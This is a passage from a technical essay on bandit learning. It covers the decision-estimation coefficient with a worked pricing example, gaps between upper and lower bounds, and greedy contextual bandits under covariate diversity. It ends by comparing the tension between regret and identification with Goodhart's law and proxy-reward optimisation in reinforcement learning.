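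D² = (√a − √b)² + (√(1 − a) − √(1 − b))²

With rates of 50% and 60%, this is 0.0101, about half the KL divergence.

Like the characteristic time, each formula describes a game. The learner announces its distributions, and an opponent picks the model with the largest loss among those that the data would hardly distinguish from M₀. In the regret version, the learner uses p both to earn reward and to gather information. In the PAC version, it gathers information with q and makes its final decision with p. Since the learner can set q equal to p, the PAC DEC is never larger than the regret DEC for a given M₀.

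The DEC of a whole class is its largest value over choices of M₀, which may be a mixture of the models in the class. The regret version also includes the loss in M₀ itself.

The seller whose demand curves cross at a price of 1 shows the difference. Let M₀ be the curve with b = 0.5, for which 1 is the best price. If the seller spreads its prices evenly on both sides of 1, with an average squared deviation of v, it loses about v/2 per customer in M₀. In a rival where b differs by d, the best price is about d away from 1, the seller loses about (v + d²)/2, and the average D² is about d²v. The constraint therefore lets the opponent choose any d up to ε/√v, and

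regret DEC(ε) = min over v of (v + ε²/v)/2 = ε

with the minimum at v = ε. For the PAC version, suppose the seller tests prices of 0.8 and 1.2, and then recommends a price of 1. The tests have v = 0.04, so d² can be at most 25ε². The recommendation loses d²/2, which gives

PAC DEC(ε) = 12.5ε²

when tests must stay between 0.8 and 1.2.

Over T customers, the relevant ε is about 1/√T, because the total D² is then about 1 and the seller still cannot reliably tell the models apart. For a million customers, ε is 0.001, the regret DEC is 0.001 per customer, or 1,000 in total, and the PAC DEC is 0.0000125. The direct calculations gave a total regret of about 490 for a simple test and a final loss of about 0.000003 for a seller that tests on all million customers. The DEC therefore scales correctly with T, as √T for total regret and 1/T for final loss, and is within a factor of about four of the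 direct results.

### What the coefficient guarantees

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst environment of a class and up to logarithmic factors,

T · regret DEC(1/√T) ≤ lowest achievable regret ≤ T · regret DEC(√(Est/T))

and that the same holds for the loss of the final decision, with the PAC DEC and without the factor T. The estimation term, Est, is the total squared Hellinger error of an algorithm that predicts observations while the data arrive. For a finite class, it is at most about the logarithm of the number of models.

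In each round, the method behind the upper bounds estimates the environment, solves the game with this estimate as M₀, and draws its next decision from the solution. The PAC version draws from q and stores p. Some estimates may be poor, but the true environment satisfies the constraint in at least half the rounds. The learner therefore picks a few rounds at random, collects fresh data using each round's q, and returns the p from the round whose estimate best fits the fresh data. The regret version cannot discard rounds with poor estimates, so it works in stages of doubling length and uses each stage to narrow the set of models for the next.

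The lower bounds hold only if the DEC is at least a constant times ε. For the PAC version, the constant is 48√2, or about 68. The seller's 12.5ε² is below 68ε for every useful ε, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the final loss. The seller's regret DEC is of order ε, but may be smaller than the regret theorem requires, since that theorem's constant is unspecified. The √T bound for this example therefore needs its own proof.

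The DEC also describes only the worst environment in a class. With K unrelated arms, both versions are of order ε√K. They reproduce the worst-case rates, at which regret and identification agree, but not the conflict that Bubeck and colleagues found in a fixed environment over a long run. The DEC does not capture irreversible loss either, because it assumes that the same decisions are available in every round.

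### Gaps between the bounds

Brukhim and colleagues object that the gaps between the upper and lower bounds can be arbitrarily large. The estimation term causes the remaining gap, and Foster and colleagues call it the main question they leave open.

In the bandit where one noiseless action identifies the good candidate among K, the learner needs to play that action only once. The PAC DEC reflects this, since it is zero once ε is below a constant, but the upper bound is on the order of log K plays because there are K models to estimate. The gap between the upper bound and the single play needed grows without limit as K increases.

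In other problems, the lower bound is too weak. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, give the example of linear bandits with d coordinates. Finding an action within ε of the best takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds, but the DEC gives a lower bound of only d/ε². With 100 coordinates, that bound is too small by a factor of 100. They explain that the DEC measures how hard it is to explore, but not how hard it is to estimate many unknown quantities at once.

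The estimation term cannot simply be added to the lower bound, because it is avoidable in some problems. With K unrelated arms, there are K averages to estimate, so the upper bound becomes K√T, ignoring logarithms, but UCB achieves regret close to √(KT).

The constants widen the gap further in the pricing example. Suppose there are 100 candidate values of b between 0.4 and 0.6, a million customers and an allowed failure probability of 1%. Even with an unspecified constant set to 1, the PAC theorem uses an ε of about 0.07 instead of 0.001. With that ε, tests at 0.8 and 1.2 rule out none of the candidates, so the guarantee is no better than it would be without any tests.

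Chen and colleagues add a second measure, the fractional covering number, which reflects how hard it is to estimate a nearly optimal decision. They use it to close the gap, up to polynomial factors, for classes that contain all mixtures of their models. They also characterise which structured bandits are learnable at all, but their upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds can differ exponentially, as can those of Hanneke and Wang.

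In classification, the VC dimension determines what is learnable, and a finite set of examples is enough to show that it is large. Brukhim and colleagues also prove that no dimension with this finite property can characterise bandit learning. Their proof starts with a class that has a large dimension, as shown by some finite set of actions. It then changes the reward of one action outside that set to encode the best action. The rewards within the set are unchanged, so the dimension is still large, but two noiseless plays are now enough to find the best action. A measure of difficulty must therefore account for every action, since any one of them might reveal the best one.

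### When exploration is nearly free

Learning the environment and earning reward conflict little when the actions that earn high reward also provide the evidence needed. For example, the seller who knew the slope of the demand curve but not its height could learn while earning, because sales at every price were informative about the height. Varied contexts can also make high-reward actions informative.

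*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a learner that sees a list of characteristics x for each person and chooses between two treatments. The average reward of treatment i is x · βᵢ, where βᵢ is an unknown list of weights. A greedy learner estimates these weights and always gives the treatment with the higher predicted reward.

Suppose one characteristic, x, is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the two treatments' weights on it are 0.1 and −0.1. Whatever its estimates are, the greedy learner gives one treatment to everyone with a positive x and the other to everyone with a negative x. Each treatment gets half the people, and the learner gets as much information about the weights as it would from a randomised trial. With noise of standard deviation 1, its chance of being wrong about which treatment has the larger weight is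 3.4% after 1,000 people and about 4 in a billion after 10,000.

The general condition, covariate diversity, requires the average of x · xᵀ to stay above a fixed positive level in every direction when we count only people on one side of any plane through the origin. Both treatments then keep receiving people who vary enough for the learner to estimate all the weights. Bastani and colleagues prove that if there are two treatments and few people for whom they are almost equally good, the greedy learner's regret grows as log T, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

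The condition is easy to violate. If everyone in the example had a positive x, the greedy learner would give everyone the same treatment and might never correct an early mistake. The condition also fails in the common model where each treatment has a fixed effect in addition to effects that depend on x, because one treatment can then look better for everyone. With more than two treatments, one of them may look worse for everyone even if the condition holds.

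Variety also helps only if what the learner finds out about one person applies to others, which is not the case in Li and colleagues' contextual bandit.

The constants in the theorem are very large. For example, when two characteristics are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 and the weights differ by 0.2, the leading term exceeds the regret of always choosing the wrong treatment until about 750 million people have been treated. The practical evidence is stronger. Bastani and colleagues report that a later study by Bietti and co-authors tested contextual bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets and found that the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them.

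The learner may not know whether the diversity condition holds, so Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First. It starts with the greedy method, checks whether each treatment is going to a sufficiently varied group of people, and switches to a standard algorithm that explores if not. Its regret also grows as log T, whether or not the condition holds and for any number of treatments.

### How far the Goodhart analogy holds

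Some of the types of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish fit the conflict between regret and identification better than others. In the regressional type, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest measure also selects for lucky noise. If the goal and the noise have the same spread around zero, a measure of 2 implies an expected goal of 1. Similarly, the arm with the highest observed average in a bandit can look better than it is. But this kind of noise only makes the goal rise more slowly than the measure. In the fixed two-arm schedules, accuracy falls as expected reward rises, so lucky noise cannot explain the conflict.

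The extremal type fits best, in the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, where a simple rule that works in one range fails outside it. Accuracy peaks at 500 pulls of the better arm out of 1,000, so someone who had seen only schedules with 100 to 500 such pulls would conclude that learners with more reward give better answers. Manheim and Garrabrant's other extremal form doesn't fit, because it requires a different process to take over beyond some threshold, and here the same formula for accuracy holds for all the schedules.

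The causal type partly fits. In one version, someone intervenes on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. The learner does this when it allocates its pulls, because the allocation affects both its reward and its knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention of this kind can work less well than a moderate one, which is also true here. Another version, in which a teacher changes the grades directly, has no counterpart here because the learner can raise its expected reward only by choosing better actions.

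The adversarial type requires a second party with its own aims, so it cannot arise with a single learner. It could arise if a company paid a team based on the revenue earned during an A/B test and then relied on that team to say which layout was better.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied learners that optimise an incorrect reward function, called the proxy, in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. As they increased the optimisation pressure step by step, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

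They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function increases steadily in one direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards higher proxy reward raises both at first. When the path reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and continue along that side, where the true reward may fall.

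The shares of pulls in a bandit also form such a solid, and reward again increases steadily in one direction, but evidence peaks in the interior and declines before the learner reaches a boundary. In the two-arm example, the evidence per pull is 0.005 when the better arm gets half the pulls, 0.0018 when it gets nine tenths, and zero when it gets them all. This decline always happens when the arms are unrelated, because pulling only the best arm can never rule out that another arm is better. Karwowski and colleagues, by contrast, found a decline in only about a fifth of their experiments.

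In both problems, the measure and the goal agree until the learner optimises the measure strongly. They differ in what is wrong with the measure. Karwowski and colleagues' learner pursues a partly mistaken reward, and a more accurate reward function would reduce the problem. In a bandit, the reward is already correct, and measuring it more accurately would not make a low-regret learner try the worse arm more often. If the run is long enough to include everyone the decision will affect, as in the patient-horizon model, total reward already gives knowledge its proper weight.

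Optimising a mistaken proxy further makes the true reward worse in absolute terms, whereas a low-regret learner keeps gaining knowledge but learns less than one that explores more over the same number of rounds.

Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early, once the proxy rises too slowly for the learner to be sure that the true reward is not falling. This prevented the true reward from declining in all their experiments, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The learner must also know how large the angle between the proxy and the true reward could be. A bandit learner, by contrast, can calculate from its own data how much evidence it has for its answer. An experimenter who wants a reliable answer can therefore set a target for that evidence, as Track-and-Stop does, instead of using reward as a proxy for knowledge.
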